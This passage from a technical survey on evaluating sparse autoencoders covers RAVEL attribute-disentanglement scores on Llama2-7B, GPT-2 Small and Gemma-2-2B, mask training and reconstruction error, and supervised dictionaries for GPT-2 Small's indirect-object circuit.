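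As with DAS, training a mask only to change the target does little to prevent it from changing the other attributes. The multi-task mask therefore adds the isolation loss from multi-task DAS. Chaudhary and Geiger trained their masks this way, as did Karvonen and colleagues, who split their 7,000 training examples evenly between changing the target and preserving the other attributes. Huang and colleagues found that multi-task masks over neurons generally worked better with no sparsity penalty, since the isolation loss already discourages unnecessary swaps.

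### What the mask cannot learn

The derivative of a latent's new strength with respect to its mask entry is

$$\frac{\partial f_j}{\partial m_j} = \frac{1}{T}\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{m_j}{T}\right)\left(1 - \sigma\!\left(\frac{m_j}{T}\right)\right)\big(f_{\text{source},j} - f_{\text{base},j}\big)$$

A mask entry gets no signal from an intervention when its latent has the same value on both inputs, and most latents are inactive on both. If a latent is active only for Mongolian cities and the training set has none, its mask entry gets no signal from any of the interventions. The entry's starting value and any sparsity penalty then determine whether the mask swaps that latent when it is tested on a held-out Mongolian city.

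Testing on new countries may therefore be harder for a masked SAE than for DAS, whose subspace could extend to countries outside the training data. Reusing the training cities in the test can make it too easy, because a mask can succeed using latents that identify individual cities, without any latent that stands for a country in general. Chaudhary and Geiger had only 40 cities and split the pairs at random, so the same cities appeared in training and test. They did this to give the SAEs their best chance.

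### Counting the supervision

An SAE is unsupervised, but an SAE with a trained mask is not. The mask trains on the same counterfactual labels as DAS and differs mainly in how much it can adjust. For the country variable in Llama2-7B, with Huang and colleagues' 16,384-latent SAE, the counts would be:

| Method | Numbers fitted with labels | What the labels give |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | None, only averages | The country |
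| L1 classifier, 158 countries | 2,588,672, most of them driven to zero | The country |
| Mask over neurons | 4,096 | The answer after a swap |
| Mask over latents | 16,384 | The answer after a swap |
| DAS, 32 dimensions | 131,072 | The answer after a swap |
| DAS, 512 dimensions | 2,097,152 | The answer after a swap |

The smallest of these DAS subspaces has eight times as many fitted parameters as the mask over latents. DAS is also more flexible because it can choose new directions, while a mask entry only switches a latent on or off, so DAS is a fair skyline even for a masked SAE. The mask over neurons has only a quarter as many entries as the mask over latents. If latents narrowly beat neurons, the extra entries could be the reason, and running the same mask over random directions would help check this.

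The risk of overfitting depends partly on how these counts compare with the amount of training data. Karvonen and colleagues' widest SAEs have about 65,000 latents, so their masks have more than nine entries for each training example. Many of those entries have no effect, because the corresponding latents are never active on the training inputs. However, the examples are not independent. Chaudhary and Geiger's training set had 2,240 interventions, all from the same 40 cities. The number of distinct entities is a better indicator of the risk of overfitting than the number of examples.

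Training time is another form of supervision that can differ between methods. Karvonen and colleagues trained their skyline, multi-task DAS with a mask, for ten passes instead of two because it has more parameters, and they judged by eye when it had converged. The longer training is reasonable, but an SAE's low score is convincing only if the SAE's mask has converged too.

Mask training also adds some randomness to the score. The benchmark's software documentation, *SAE Bench* on PyPI, recommends using the same batch size for every SAE, because changing it can slightly alter the mask and therefore the score. A researcher comparing two similar SAEs should repeat the selection with several random seeds. This is slow, since each training step runs the language model. On one consumer graphics card, the attribute test took about 45 minutes per SAE with 16,000 latents, while the test that selects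 latents by mean difference took three minutes.

### Fixing the number of latents

Swapping more features generally raises the cause score and lowers the isolation score. Huang and colleagues saw this when they varied the size of the feature from about 1% to about 50% of the available dimensions. Swapping everything and swapping nothing both give a disentanglement score near 50%. Two methods tested at different sizes might therefore score differently only because of the difference in size.

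A mask with no size limit can also select far more than a handful of features. At layer 1 of GPT-2 Small, Chaudhary and Geiger's country mask swapped 89% of the neurons, and their continent mask swapped 12%. For an SAE released by OpenAI, the country mask swapped only 1.5% of all latents but roughly 70% of the active ones, since about 98% were inactive. Such a set of latents may still separate the country from the continent, but a person could not easily read it as "the country latents".

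It helps to report both how many latents the mask selects and how many of those are active on a typical pair. The total alone can overstate how many latents matter, because it may include some that are never active and so have no effect.

Selecting the same number of latents from every dictionary makes comparisons easier, though the right number depends on the dictionary. Karvonen and colleagues delete between 5 and 500 latents in their concept-removal tests and concentrate on 20, which is few enough for a person to inspect. Twenty latents are about 0.5% of their smallest dictionaries and 0.03% of their largest. If a wider dictionary splits "France" into latents for its regions, 20 latents will cover less of the concept. Comparing scores for several numbers of latents can help show whether a dictionary splits the concept or lacks it altogether.

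The same size limit should apply to the supervised reference. Twenty latents span at most 20 dimensions, so if a 512-dimensional DAS subspace does better, the reason could be better directions or just more of them. Also running DAS with 20 dimensions would separate these two explanations.

### Reconstruction error

Decoding the swapped latents gives $W_d f + b_d$. Even when no latent is swapped, this is only the SAE's approximation $\hat h_b$ of the base activation $h_b$. The alternative is to add the missing part back:

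$$\tilde h = W_d f + b_d + (h_b - \hat h_b) = h_b + W_d\,(f - f_{\text{base}})$$

When the autoencoder's reconstruction error is added back to its output, swapping no latents leaves the activation unchanged, so any change comes from the selected latents alone. Karvonen and colleagues add the error back in their concept-removal tests for that reason. They leave it out of their attribute test because adding it back lowered the cause score and often cut the disentanglement score by about 0.02.

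A small example suggests why adding the error back would lower the cause score. Suppose the country coordinate is 1 in the base and −1 in the source, but the SAE reconstructs these as 0.4 and −0.4. Swapping the country latents and discarding the error gives −0.4, so the country flips. Adding the error back restores the missing 0.6 of the base's value, giving −0.4 + 0.6 = 0.2, so the country doesn't flip. The score is higher without the error partly because discarding it removes some of the base's value, which is not an effect of the latents.

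Adding the error back can also inflate an SAE's isolation score. Suppose the SAE has no language latents and reconstructs the language coordinate as 0. Discarding the error removes the language information before any swap, which lowers the score. Adding the error back preserves that information through every swap, so the score is perfect even though the SAE has not represented the language.

Adding the error back measures whether the selected latents control the variable within an otherwise intact activation. Leaving it out also tests whether the SAE's reconstruction can replace the original activation, which is a stricter test of the dictionary as a whole but makes a low score harder to interpret. Chaudhary and Geiger also measured reconstruction with no swap. At layer 1, GPT-2 Small kept about 95% of its correct answers with OpenAI's SAE, but with an SAE by Joseph Bloom it kept only 56%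 of those about countries and 47% of those about continents. A mask for Bloom's SAE therefore starts from a model that has already lost about half of the correct answers it is supposed to preserve.

Neurons and DAS have no reconstruction error, so the choice of convention affects only the SAE's score. A gain of 0.02 is a weak reason to prefer one convention. It is better to report the scores under both, along with the score when no latents are swapped.

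### A procedure for the test

1. **Split the data.** Hold out both entities and prompt templates. Huang and colleagues provide one split for each but don't hold out both at once, whereas Wu's tutorial tests on new names in new templates. Fixed public splits make results comparable. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, describe a competition with 100,000 training, 16,000 validation and 1,000 test examples for a city's country, continent and language. For the task with names like Mary and John, the organisers also keep a private test set whose names and objects appear in none of the public training or test data.
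2. **Choose the site.** Use the supervised reference and the validation data to pick a layer and token where the variable is separable. Huang and colleagues instead reported each method's best layer on the test data, which can reward a layer that did well by chance.
3. **Select the latents.** Use only the training data, and give neurons the same selection rule as latents. Set the penalty, threshold and feature budget on the validation data.
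4. **Freeze the selection.** Round every mask entry to 0 or 1, then check that the rounded mask still works on the validation data.
5. **Intervene on held-out entities and prompts.** Run the swaps with the reconstruction error added back and without it, and run the same prompts with no latents swapped.
6. **Report the feature count with the scores.** Give the number of latents selected, the number active on a typical pair, the cause and isolation scores separately, and how much they vary when the selection is repeated.

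## Attribute tests: changing a city's country but not its language

Researchers have used the RAVEL dataset to test sparse dictionaries on three language models. The best dictionary scored 49% on Llama2-7B, 73% on GPT-2 Small and 83% on Gemma-2-2B. The scores on Llama2-7B and GPT-2 Small are about what a method would get without separating any attributes.

### What RAVEL contains

Huang and colleagues collected five types of entity, with 23 attributes in total:

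| Entity type | Entities | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| City | 3,552 | Country, continent, language, latitude, longitude, timezone |
| Nobel laureate | 928 | Field, award year, birth year, country of birth, gender |
| Verb | 986 | Definition, past tense, pronunciation, third-person singular |
| Physical object | 563 | Biological category, colour, size, texture |
| Occupation | 799 | Duty, industry, work location, gender bias |

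The chosen attributes are related in different ways. A city's country determines its continent, but its timezone is only a good clue to its country. Latitude and longitude are only weakly correlated, but both are numbers from a similar range.

The test uses two kinds of prompt. An attribute prompt is meant to be completed with an attribute's value, as in "Paris is in the continent of", and some use a data format such as JSON or begin with solved examples. An entity prompt is a Wikipedia sentence that mentions the entity but isn't meant to elicit any of its attributes. The base has to be an attribute prompt, since the test needs an answer to check, but the source can be either kind. Using Wikipedia sentences as sources makes the test harder to pass by accident, because the feature has to encode Tokyo's country even when the prompt doesn't call for it.

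After Huang and colleagues filtered for facts that Llama2-7B can recall, 2,800 entities remained, and the model's accuracy was between 94% and 97% for each type. For latitude and longitude, they accepted any answer within two degrees.

They then split the data in two ways. The entity split uses half of the entities for training and a quarter each for validation and testing, with the same prompt templates throughout. The context split keeps the entities the same and divides the templates instead. A method that memorises facts about each training city could do well on the context split but would fail on the entity split.

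### Cause, isolation and the score for doing nothing

Let $\hat y$ be the model's answer after a swap of the feature for attribute $A$. As before, $A_s$ is the source's value of $A$, and $A^*_b$ is the base's value of another attribute $A^*$. The scores are

$$\mathrm{Cause}(A) = \Pr\big[\hat y = A_s\big], \qquad \mathrm{Iso}(A) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|-1}\sum_{A^* \neq A}\Pr\big[\hat y = A^*_b\big]$$

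$$\mathrm{Disentangle}(A) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\mathrm{Cause}(A) + \mathrm{Iso}(A)\big]$$

The cause score uses prompts that ask for $A$, and each term of the isolation score uses prompts that ask for one of the other attributes. The score for an entity type is the average over its attributes, and the overall score is the average over the five types.

Suppose we test an imaginary country feature on two cities and three attributes, and the model answers as follows:

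| Base | Source | Question | Wanted answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | Tokyo | Country | Japan | Japan |
| Paris | Tokyo | Continent | Europe | Asia |
| Paris | Tokyo | Language | French | French |
| Tokyo | Paris | Country | France | Japan |
| Tokyo | Paris | Continent | Asia | Asia |
| Tokyo | Paris | Language | Japanese | Japanese |

One of the two country answers is right, so the cause score is 50%. The continent stays the same in one of the two cases and the language in both, so the isolation score is 75%. The disentanglement score is the average of the two, 62.5%.

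The imaginary feature's disentanglement score is only a quarter of the way from 50% to 100%, and a swap that did nothing would score 50%. Such a swap would get both country answers wrong and the other four right, for a cause score of 0% and an isolation score of 100%. Swapping the whole activation would ideally do the reverse and also score 50%.

The exact score for doing nothing depends on the data. If the model gets only 95% of the original answers right, the score is about 48%. If some pairs share the target value, doing nothing counts as a successful change for those pairs, and the score goes up. One Llama2-7B experiment comes close to measuring this score directly. Huang and colleagues trained a mask over neurons for a laureate's birth year. Swapping the selected neurons changed the birth year 0.3% of the time and left other attributes alone 98.6% of the time, so a feature with almost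 no effect scored 49.5%, the average of the two.

### Llama2-7B: an SAE at the do-nothing score

Huang and colleagues intervened on the residual stream at the last token of the entity's name, using layer 16 for cities and layer 7 for everything else. They trained an SAE for each type of entity, on 100,000 Wikipedia sentences that mentioned one of the training entities, and selected its latents with a classifier. These are the overall disentanglement scores, in percent:

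| Method | New entities | New prompt templates |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE latents | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Neurons, mask | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Neurons, multi-task mask | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

(Principal components are the directions along which the activations vary most.)

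Leaving the activation unchanged would score about 48% here, so the SAE essentially failed to separate the two attributes, and the adversarial probe did little better. Swapping the whole activation scored below that baseline, possibly because some of the information about an entity is stored at other tokens, so even a complete swap often fails to change the answer. Multi-task DAS beat the baseline by 12 points on new entities and 18 on new templates, a modest success.

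An average near 50% can come from opposite failures, as the cause and isolation scores for new cities show:

| Attribute | SAE latents (cause / isolation) | Neurons, multi-task mask | Multi-task DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 70.0 / 40.4 | 73.0 / 58.6 | 65.6 / 82.7 |
| Continent | 15.2 / 82.5 | 68.2 / 72.6 | 69.2 / 92.1 |
| Language | 5.0 / 91.8 | 52.3 / 56.7 | 51.7 / 86.4 |
| Latitude | 17.4 / 92.1 | 55.2 / 59.1 | 47.6 / 91.4 |
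| Longitude | 21.2 / 93.3 | 54.4 / 59.9 | 46.0 / 93.1 |
| Timezone | 13.6 / 91.1 | 56.4 / 75.7 | 62.4 / 92.9 |

Swapping the SAE's country latents usually changed the country, but it also changed most of the other answers. Swapping its language latents changed almost nothing. The average doesn't show which of these problems the SAE had, and a researcher would need to know that to improve it.

This is weak evidence about SAEs in general. The training set of 100,000 sentences is tiny compared with the 50 million to 8 billion tokens used to train the Gemma-2-2B dictionaries described below. The classifier may also have picked the wrong latents, since it had no information about the effect of a swap.

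The results also depended on the layer. Multi-task DAS could change the country of new cities fairly reliably from layer 8 onwards, but its isolation score was only about 50% at layer 8 and rose to about 80% by layer 16.

### GPT-2 Small: country against continent

Chaudhary and Geiger tested whether the latents of four publicly available SAEs could be used to change a city's country without changing its continent, and the reverse. GPT-2 Small is a weak model, so they put five solved examples at the start of each prompt. They kept only cities whose name is a single token and whose country and continent the model knew, which left 40 cities.

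OpenAI's SAE keeps only the strongest latents for each activation, and Joseph Bloom's has the standard design. The two from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, were also trained to keep the language model's output the same after reconstruction. The table gives disentanglement scores in percent, first for changing the country and then for changing the continent. It also gives the percentage of countries and continents that GPT-2 Small still got right when it ran on each SAE's reconstruction with no swap.

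| Features | Score, layer 1 | Score, layer 5 | Answers kept, layer 1 | Answers kept, layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 71 / 72 | 73 / 72 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| OpenAI SAE | 73 / 73 | 70 / 70 | 95 / 95 | 88 / 90 |
| Bloom SAE | 43 / 45 | 64 / 62 | 56 / 47 | 77 / 86 |
| Apollo SAEs | 54 / 52 and 59 / 57 | 44 / 40 and 44 / 39 | 67 / 35 and 1 / 0 | 84 / 76 and 83 / 61 |
| DAS | 94 / 96 | 94 / 96 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |

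Chaudhary and Geiger conclude that only OpenAI's SAE matches the neurons and that no SAE comes close to DAS. But the neurons probably did not separate the attributes. Forty cities give exactly 1,600 ordered pairs, which is the number of swaps reported for each attribute, so the data apparently includes pairs on the same continent and pairs of a city with itself. Suppose 47% of pairs share a continent. Swapping all the neurons would then change the country every time and leave the continent correct 47% of the time, for an average score of about 73%. Swapping none of them would also score about 73% when the continent is the target.

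The neuron results at layer 1 fit this pattern closely. The model got 96% of countries and 46% of continents right when the country was the target, and 97% and 48% when the continent was. Since the country mask swapped 89% of the neurons and the continent mask only 12%, the masks seem to have learned to swap nearly everything for one attribute and nearly nothing for the other. OpenAI's SAE had almost the same scores, with 95% and 51% for the country target and 97% and 49% for the continent target. If this reading is right, the tie between neurons and the best SAE means both failed completely. The DAS result still stands, because DAS got at least 91% of both attributes right for either target.

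The other SAEs score lower at least partly because they lose answers even without a swap. Bloom's SAE loses about half of them at layer 1, so we can't conclude from its 43% that its latents mix country and continent more than neurons do. One of Apollo's SAEs kept only 1% of countries at layer 1 without a swap, but the country was right 82% of the time after a swap of its continent latents. These figures are hard to reconcile, and one may be a mistake.

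Results from layers after 7 are less informative about the features because GPT-2 Small has by then started moving information about the city to later tokens, which lowers the DAS score. By layer 11, every SAE preserved 100% of the answers, however poor its reconstruction, since activations at the city's token no longer affected the answer.

### Gemma-2-2B: higher scores, and a preference for high L0

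Karvonen and colleagues included six attributes in their benchmark: a city's country, continent and language, and a laureate's country of birth, field and gender. They kept the 500 entities and 90 templates on which the model was most accurate. Their supervised skyline scored 87%.

They trained SAEs of seven designs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with L0 values from about 20 to 1,000. Scores generally rose with L0 and were best above 400, although researchers usually choose values between 20 and 200 to keep latents interpretable. Among the widest SAEs, Matryoshka SAEs, which learn dictionaries nested inside one another, scored best at L0 values between 40 and 200.

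Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a low L0 forces several concepts into each active latent. This happened in the two-dimensional example, where a latent for French-speaking France gave a lower loss than separate latents for the country and the language. But a low L0 also makes reconstruction worse, and this test discards whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. Some of the gain from a higher L0 could therefore come from preserving more of the model's knowledge rather than from separating concepts better. Comparing scores with and without the reconstruction error at each L0 would help distinguish these two effects.

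Three papers from 2026 give more precise numbers for this model. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports 58.4% for an SAE with an L0 of 81 and 61.9% for one with an L0 of 162, both trained on 500 million tokens. More training data made little difference. With an L0 of about 80, the score was 55.6% after 5 million tokens, 58.9% after 25 million and 58.4% after 500 million.

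*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested an SAE with about 65,000 latents from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection for the Gemma 2 models. The SAE had a disentanglement score of 70.6% and a cause score of 67.6%. Repeating the test with new random seeds changed the disentanglement score by only about 0.1 points but the cause score by about 1.9. The isolation score must have moved in the opposite direction, so the mask seems to reach a slightly different trade-off between cause and isolation each time.

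*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest scores. Its dictionary, BeFOND, has no encoder. A standard encoder computes most latents in a single step, each from its own projection of the activation, so two latents with overlapping directions can both respond to the same evidence. BeFOND instead starts from a guess and updates it ten times. In each update, a latent that already accounts for part of the activation reduces the evidence for latents that overlap with it. BeFOND's training rule is also designed to let rarely active latents learn as fast as common ones.

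| Dictionary for Gemma-2-2B | Latents | Training tokens | Cause | Isolation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka SAE, L0 of 400 | 524,000 | 50 million | 70.8 | 77.8 | 74.3 |
| BatchTopK SAE, L0 of 800 | 524,000 | 50 million | 71.9 | 77.6 | 74.8 |
| Gemma Scope SAE | 524,000 | 8 billion | – | – | 75.6 |
| BeFOND | 16,000 | 50 million | 75.9 | 81.3 | 78.6 |
| BeFOND | 524,000 | 50 million | 80.0 | 85.4 | 82.7 |

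(A BatchTopK SAE keeps the strongest latents across a whole batch of activations.)

Even the smallest BeFOND dictionary beat every ordinary SAE in the comparison. Repeated updates alone don't explain the gain, because another dictionary that infers its latents iteratively but learns its directions with a standard optimiser reached only 68.5% at the largest width. Vafaii and colleagues report the better result from two L0 values for each baseline, which favours the baselines. The effect was small, with an increase in L0 from 200 to 400 raising the largest Matryoshka SAE from 73.4% to 74.3%.

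So the claim that no unsupervised dictionary comes close to the supervised skyline no longer holds for this test. But Vafaii and colleagues compared BeFOND only with other dictionaries, so their results don't show how much it outperforms neurons. The mask can also swap any number of latents, so a high score doesn't mean that a few latents encode the country. Some of the score may also come from having many directions to choose from, since *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that trained SAEs significantly beat partly random ones at causal editing in only 20 of 30 comparisons.

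### Why the three sets of scores are not comparable

| | Llama2-7B | GPT-2 Small | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes | 23, for five entity types | Country and continent | Six, for cities and laureates |
| How latents were selected | Classifier | Trained mask | Trained mask |
| Dictionary's training text | Sentences about the entities | General text | General text |
| Score without separation | About 48% | About 73% | About 50% |
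| Best dictionary | 48.6% | 73% | 82.7% |
| Supervised skyline | 60.1% to 65.6% | 94% to 96% | 87% |

The choice of attributes strongly affects the skyline. Multi-task DAS scored 73.4% on cities in Llama2-7B but only 49.5% on verbs, and the overall average of 60.1% includes both. If we average Huang and colleagues' results over only the six attributes that Karvonen and colleagues use, multi-task DAS rises to about 73% on new entities and 74% on new templates. The SAE's scores barely rise, to about 52% and 47%. Easier attributes therefore explain part of the gap between the skylines but very little of the gap between the SAEs. The rest must come from the model, the dictionaries or how latents were selected, and all three differed between these experiments.

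A given flaw also lowers the score more when there are fewer attributes. For example, a country feature might always change the country and exactly one other attribute. Huang and colleagues' city data has five other attributes, so this feature's isolation score would be 80% and its disentanglement score 90%. The disentanglement score would fall to 75% in Karvonen and colleagues' version, which has two other attributes, and to 50% in Chaudhary and Geiger's test, where only the continent has to be preserved.

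A fairer comparison is how much of the gap between the score without separation and the skyline each dictionary closes. On GPT-2 Small, the best SAE closes none of this gap, and on Llama2-7B it closes about 5% on new entities and none on new templates. On Gemma-2-2B, the BatchTopK SAE closes about two thirds and BeFOND almost nine tenths. The Gemma figures assume that doing nothing scores 50%. If many pairs of laureates share a gender or a field, the true starting point is higher and both fractions are smaller.

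### Attributes that resist separation

A disentanglement score of 100% may be impossible for any method. With ordinary DAS on Llama2-7B, swapping the feature for almost any city attribute also tended to change the continent and the timezone. Multi-task training removed most of these side effects. Continent and timezone are linked partly because timezone names such as "Europe/Moscow" begin with the name of a continent.

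It could also separate language from continent, but not country from language or latitude from longitude. Huang and colleagues compare these failures to the ripple effects of editing a fact in a language model, where changing one fact changes others that depend on it.

For country and language, the test could score the wrong answer as correct. The causal model behind the Paris example looks up *Country* and *Language* separately from *City*. If Llama2-7B instead works out the language from the country in later layers, swapping France for Japan would correctly lead it to answer that people in Paris speak Japanese. The isolation score would count this as a failure, even if the feature represented exactly the country. The right response would be to change the causal model so that language depends on country.

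Changing a city's country in GPT-2 Small usually left its continent unchanged, even though a country determines its continent in the real world. When Chaudhary and Geiger changed the country with DAS, the model still gave the city's original continent 93% of the time at layer 1 and 91% at layer 5. The model could be made to treat a city as Japanese and European at once, so it must have been retrieving the continent without going through the country that DAS had changed. Researchers therefore have to measure in each model whether attributes can be separated, because they can't infer this from real-world geography.

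Latitude and longitude are more puzzling because neither determines the other. The network may store them together as a position or use shared mechanisms to produce both. The results don't distinguish these possibilities.

Verbs probably provide the clearest example of attributes that the network doesn't store separately. For new verbs, ordinary DAS changed the past tense 92% of the time but preserved the other attributes only 12% of the time. Multi-task DAS preserved them 88% of the time but changed the past tense only 1% of the time. A model presumably builds both "walked" and "walks" from "walk", so it may not have a past-tense variable that can be swapped without also swapping the verb. It would be unreasonable to penalize an SAE for lacking one.

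This is a reason to report results for each pair of attributes, and to judge an SAE mainly on the pairs that a supervised method can separate. Averages can hide a complete failure on the pair of most interest. Suppose a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B could never change a city's country without also changing its language, or the reverse, but was otherwise perfect. Its isolation score would be 50% for country, 50% for language and 100% for the other four attributes. Averaging within cities and laureates and then across the two gives 83%, only two points below BeFOND's 85.4%.

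## Supervised dictionaries for a known circuit in GPT-2 Small

Researchers can test an SAE more fairly than RAVEL does by using a task whose internal steps they have already traced, because they can then choose variables that the network is known to use. The best-studied example is indirect object identification, in which GPT-2 Small reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" and predicts the indirect object, "Mary", as the next word.

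### The task and its circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads. An attention head moves information between tokens. It compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each earlier token, and copies a value vector from the tokens whose keys match best. The main part of the circuit works in three steps:

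1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads detect that the name has already appeared and record where.
2. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry this signal to the last token, where it turns the next heads' queries away from "John".
3. Name mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

The circuit also contains backup name movers, which take over when researchers disable the regular ones, so intervening on a single head may change very little. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov and colleagues intervene at once on the outputs of a group of heads with the same job, such as all the name movers and their backups. They call such a group a cross-section.

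Three attributes describe what these heads pass along: the indirect object (Mary), the subject (John), and the order (whether the indirect object comes first or second). The attributes can vary independently, unlike a city's country and continent, and 216 names give about 93,000 combinations. Makelov and colleagues trained on half of the names, objects and places and tested on the other half. They also reserved one of their three sentence templates for testing.

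### Building a dictionary from averages

A supervised dictionary has one vector for each value of each attribute. To get the vector for Mary as the indirect object, Makelov and colleagues average a head's activation over all the prompts where Mary has that role, and subtract the average over all prompts:

$$u_{\text{IO}=\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}\big[h \mid \text{IO}=\text{Mary}\big] - \mathbb{E}[h]$$

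The reconstruction of an activation is the overall average plus the vectors for the prompt's three values:

$$\hat h = \mathbb{E}[h] + u_{\text{IO}=\text{Mary}} + u_{\text{S}=\text{John}} + u_{\text{order}=\text{first}}$$

This has the same form as an SAE's reconstruction with three active latents, except that each vector's strength is fixed. A fixed strength seems reasonable here, because a name is either the indirect object or it isn't. A sample of 20,000 prompts was enough to compute vectors for the queries, keys, values and outputs of all 26 heads.

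Changing an attribute means subtracting one vector and adding another. Suppose a head's activation has two entries, with these values:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Overall average | (2, 1) |
| Vector for Mary as indirect object | (1, 0) |
| Vector for Mike as indirect object | (−0.5, 1) |
| Vector for John as subject | (0.1, −0.3) |
| Vector for indirect object first | (0, −0.2) |
| Actual activation on the Mary prompt | (3.2, 0.6) |

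The reconstruction is (3.1, 0.5), which differs from the actual activation, (3.2, 0.6), by (0.1, 0.1). To change Mary to Mike, one computes (3.2, 0.6) − (1, 0) + (−0.5, 1) = (1.7, 1.6). The edit starts from the actual activation, so it keeps the part that the dictionary failed to reconstruct. The edit has worked if the head's activation on "When Mike and John went to the store…" is about (1.7, 1.6).

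### When averages are not enough

Averages work because the three attributes are independent in these prompts. Suppose instead that an activation is (±1, ±1), where the first entry gives a city's country and the second its language, and that the signs agree in 80% of the data. The average activation for a country with sign +1 is (1, 0.6), so the country vector also has a language component. Changing the country of a city at (1, 1) subtracts (1, 0.6) and adds (−1, −0.6). The result is (−1, −0.2), so the edit also flips the sign of the language entry.

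For correlated attributes, Makelov and colleagues recommend least-squares regression, which fits all the vectors together:

$$\min_{u}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p}\Big\lVert h(p) - \bar h - \sum_{i} u_{i,\,a_i(p)}\Big\rVert_2^2$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation and $a_i(p)$ is the value of attribute $i$ on prompt $p$. In the example, regression recovers (1, 0) for the country and (0, 1) for the language, because it can use the 20% of cities where the signs disagree to determine which entry belongs to which attribute.

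One advantage of averages is that including an irrelevant attribute does little harm. If an attribute is not linearly readable from an activation, its vectors shrink to zero as the data grows.

### Checking the attributes

The choice of attributes still matters a great deal. Makelov and colleagues also described each prompt by its first, second and third names, which contain the same information as the original attributes, but the resulting dictionary approximated the model's behaviour poorly. In another test, they gave "Mary in first place" and "Mary in second place" separate vectors. This more flexible dictionary produced almost the same reconstructions as the original, which suggests that the heads represent name and order separately.

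The vectors also fit what Wang and colleagues had found about the circuit. A head's attention to a token depends on the dot product of a query and a key. If both are sums of dictionary vectors, the dot product splits into one term for each pair of vectors. In a name mover in layer 10, most terms were close to zero. The large ones paired subject with subject and order with order, as expected from the circuit. An unexpected negative term paired the indirect object in the query with the indirect object in the key. This head seems to suppress attention to both names and use their order to choose between them.

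### Sufficiency and necessity of reconstructions

The first of the three tests measures whether a dictionary's reconstructions contain what the model needs for the task. It uses the logit difference $D$, the model's score for "Mary" as the next token minus its score for "John". $D$ is more sensitive than accuracy because a head can contribute to the answer without deciding it. $D$ averages about 3.3 on the test prompts.

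To test sufficiency, Makelov and colleagues replace the activations in a cross-section with their reconstructions and divide the new logit difference by the original one:

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{D(h \leftarrow \hat h)}{D(\text{no change})}$$

To test necessity, they remove the reconstruction and keep only the overall average plus the reconstruction error. If the error contains nothing useful for the task, the model should do as badly as it does with the average alone:

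$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{\big|D(h \leftarrow \bar h + h - \hat h) - D(h \leftarrow \bar h)\big|}{\big|D(\text{no change}) - D(h \leftarrow \bar h)\big|}$$

The average is a better substitute than a vector of zeros because it preserves what all the prompts share, such as their grammar.

Suppose the logit difference is 3.3 normally, 3.0 with the reconstructions, 0.3 with the average, and 0.9 with the average plus the error. Sufficiency is 3.0/3.3, or 0.91, and necessity is 1 − (0.9 − 0.3)/(3.3 − 0.3), or 0.8.

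The sufficiency and necessity scores are useful only together, because a dictionary can score high on sufficiency without capturing anything that varies between prompts. If a cross-section matters so little that replacing it with its average leaves a logit difference of 2.8, a dictionary that always outputs the average gets a sufficiency score of 0.85. Its necessity score is 0, because its reconstruction error contains all the variation between prompts.

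The supervised dictionary did well on both. So did ordinary SAEs trained only on these prompts, although Makelov and colleagues had described the same kind of SAE as significantly worse than the supervised dictionary in their May 2024 preprint. SAEs trained on general web text did worse in both versions of the paper. Perfect scores on both measures wouldn't show that a dictionary separates the attributes, because the neurons themselves would also get perfect scores.

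### Editing with a few latents

The second test asks whether changing a few latents can change one attribute. The source is a counterfactual prompt that differs from the base in that attribute alone. Let $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ be the strengths of latent $i$ on the base and the source, and let $w_i$ be its direction. Makelov and colleagues look for a set $R$ of latents to remove and a set $A$ to add, with at most $k$ latents in total, that bring the base activation as close as possible to the source activation:

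$$\min_{|R \cup A| \le k}\; \Big\lVert h_b - \sum_{i \in R} \alpha_i w_i + \sum_{i \in A} \beta_i w_i - h_s \Big\rVert_2^2$$

Finding the best sets is computationally hard in general, so they use a greedy search. *SAGE* (Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that tries every exchange of one base latent for one source latent, keeps the exchange that brings the activation closest to the source, and repeats until the budget runs out. With $k = 2$, the SAE edit removes one latent and adds one, as a supervised edit does.

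Edit accuracy is the fraction of prompts on which the model predicts the same next token after the edit as after swapping in the true source activation. Makelov and colleagues report in the preprint that the supervised edits agreed with the true swap on more than 80% of prompts in every case. They compute all the edited activations in advance and insert them together. Editing one layer after another would apply the same change twice, because later heads receive the results of earlier edits.

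The predicted effect depends on where the edit takes place. Changing the indirect object in the name movers' outputs should change the answer to the new name. Changing the order in the S-inhibition heads should disrupt the name movers and make "John" more likely. Edits to the subject are mostly uninformative. Even the true swap rarely changes the prediction, so making no edit already scores well.

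### Why the size of an edit matters

In the city tests, the source differs from the base in many attributes, so a swap that copies the entire activation loses points for isolation. Here the source differs in only one attribute, and copying the entire activation defines the correct answer. That swap therefore gets perfect edit accuracy without separating one attribute from another.

Limiting an edit to two latents doesn't prevent it from replacing the whole reconstruction. Makelov and colleagues describe an SAE with one latent for every combination of indirect object, subject and name order. To change Mary to Mike, the edit removes the latent for "Mary, John, Mary first" and adds the one for "Mike, John, Mike first". The edit is perfect, but it replaces the whole reconstruction.

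They therefore also measure how much of the reconstruction an edit removes. The weight of latent $i$, with strength $f_i$, is

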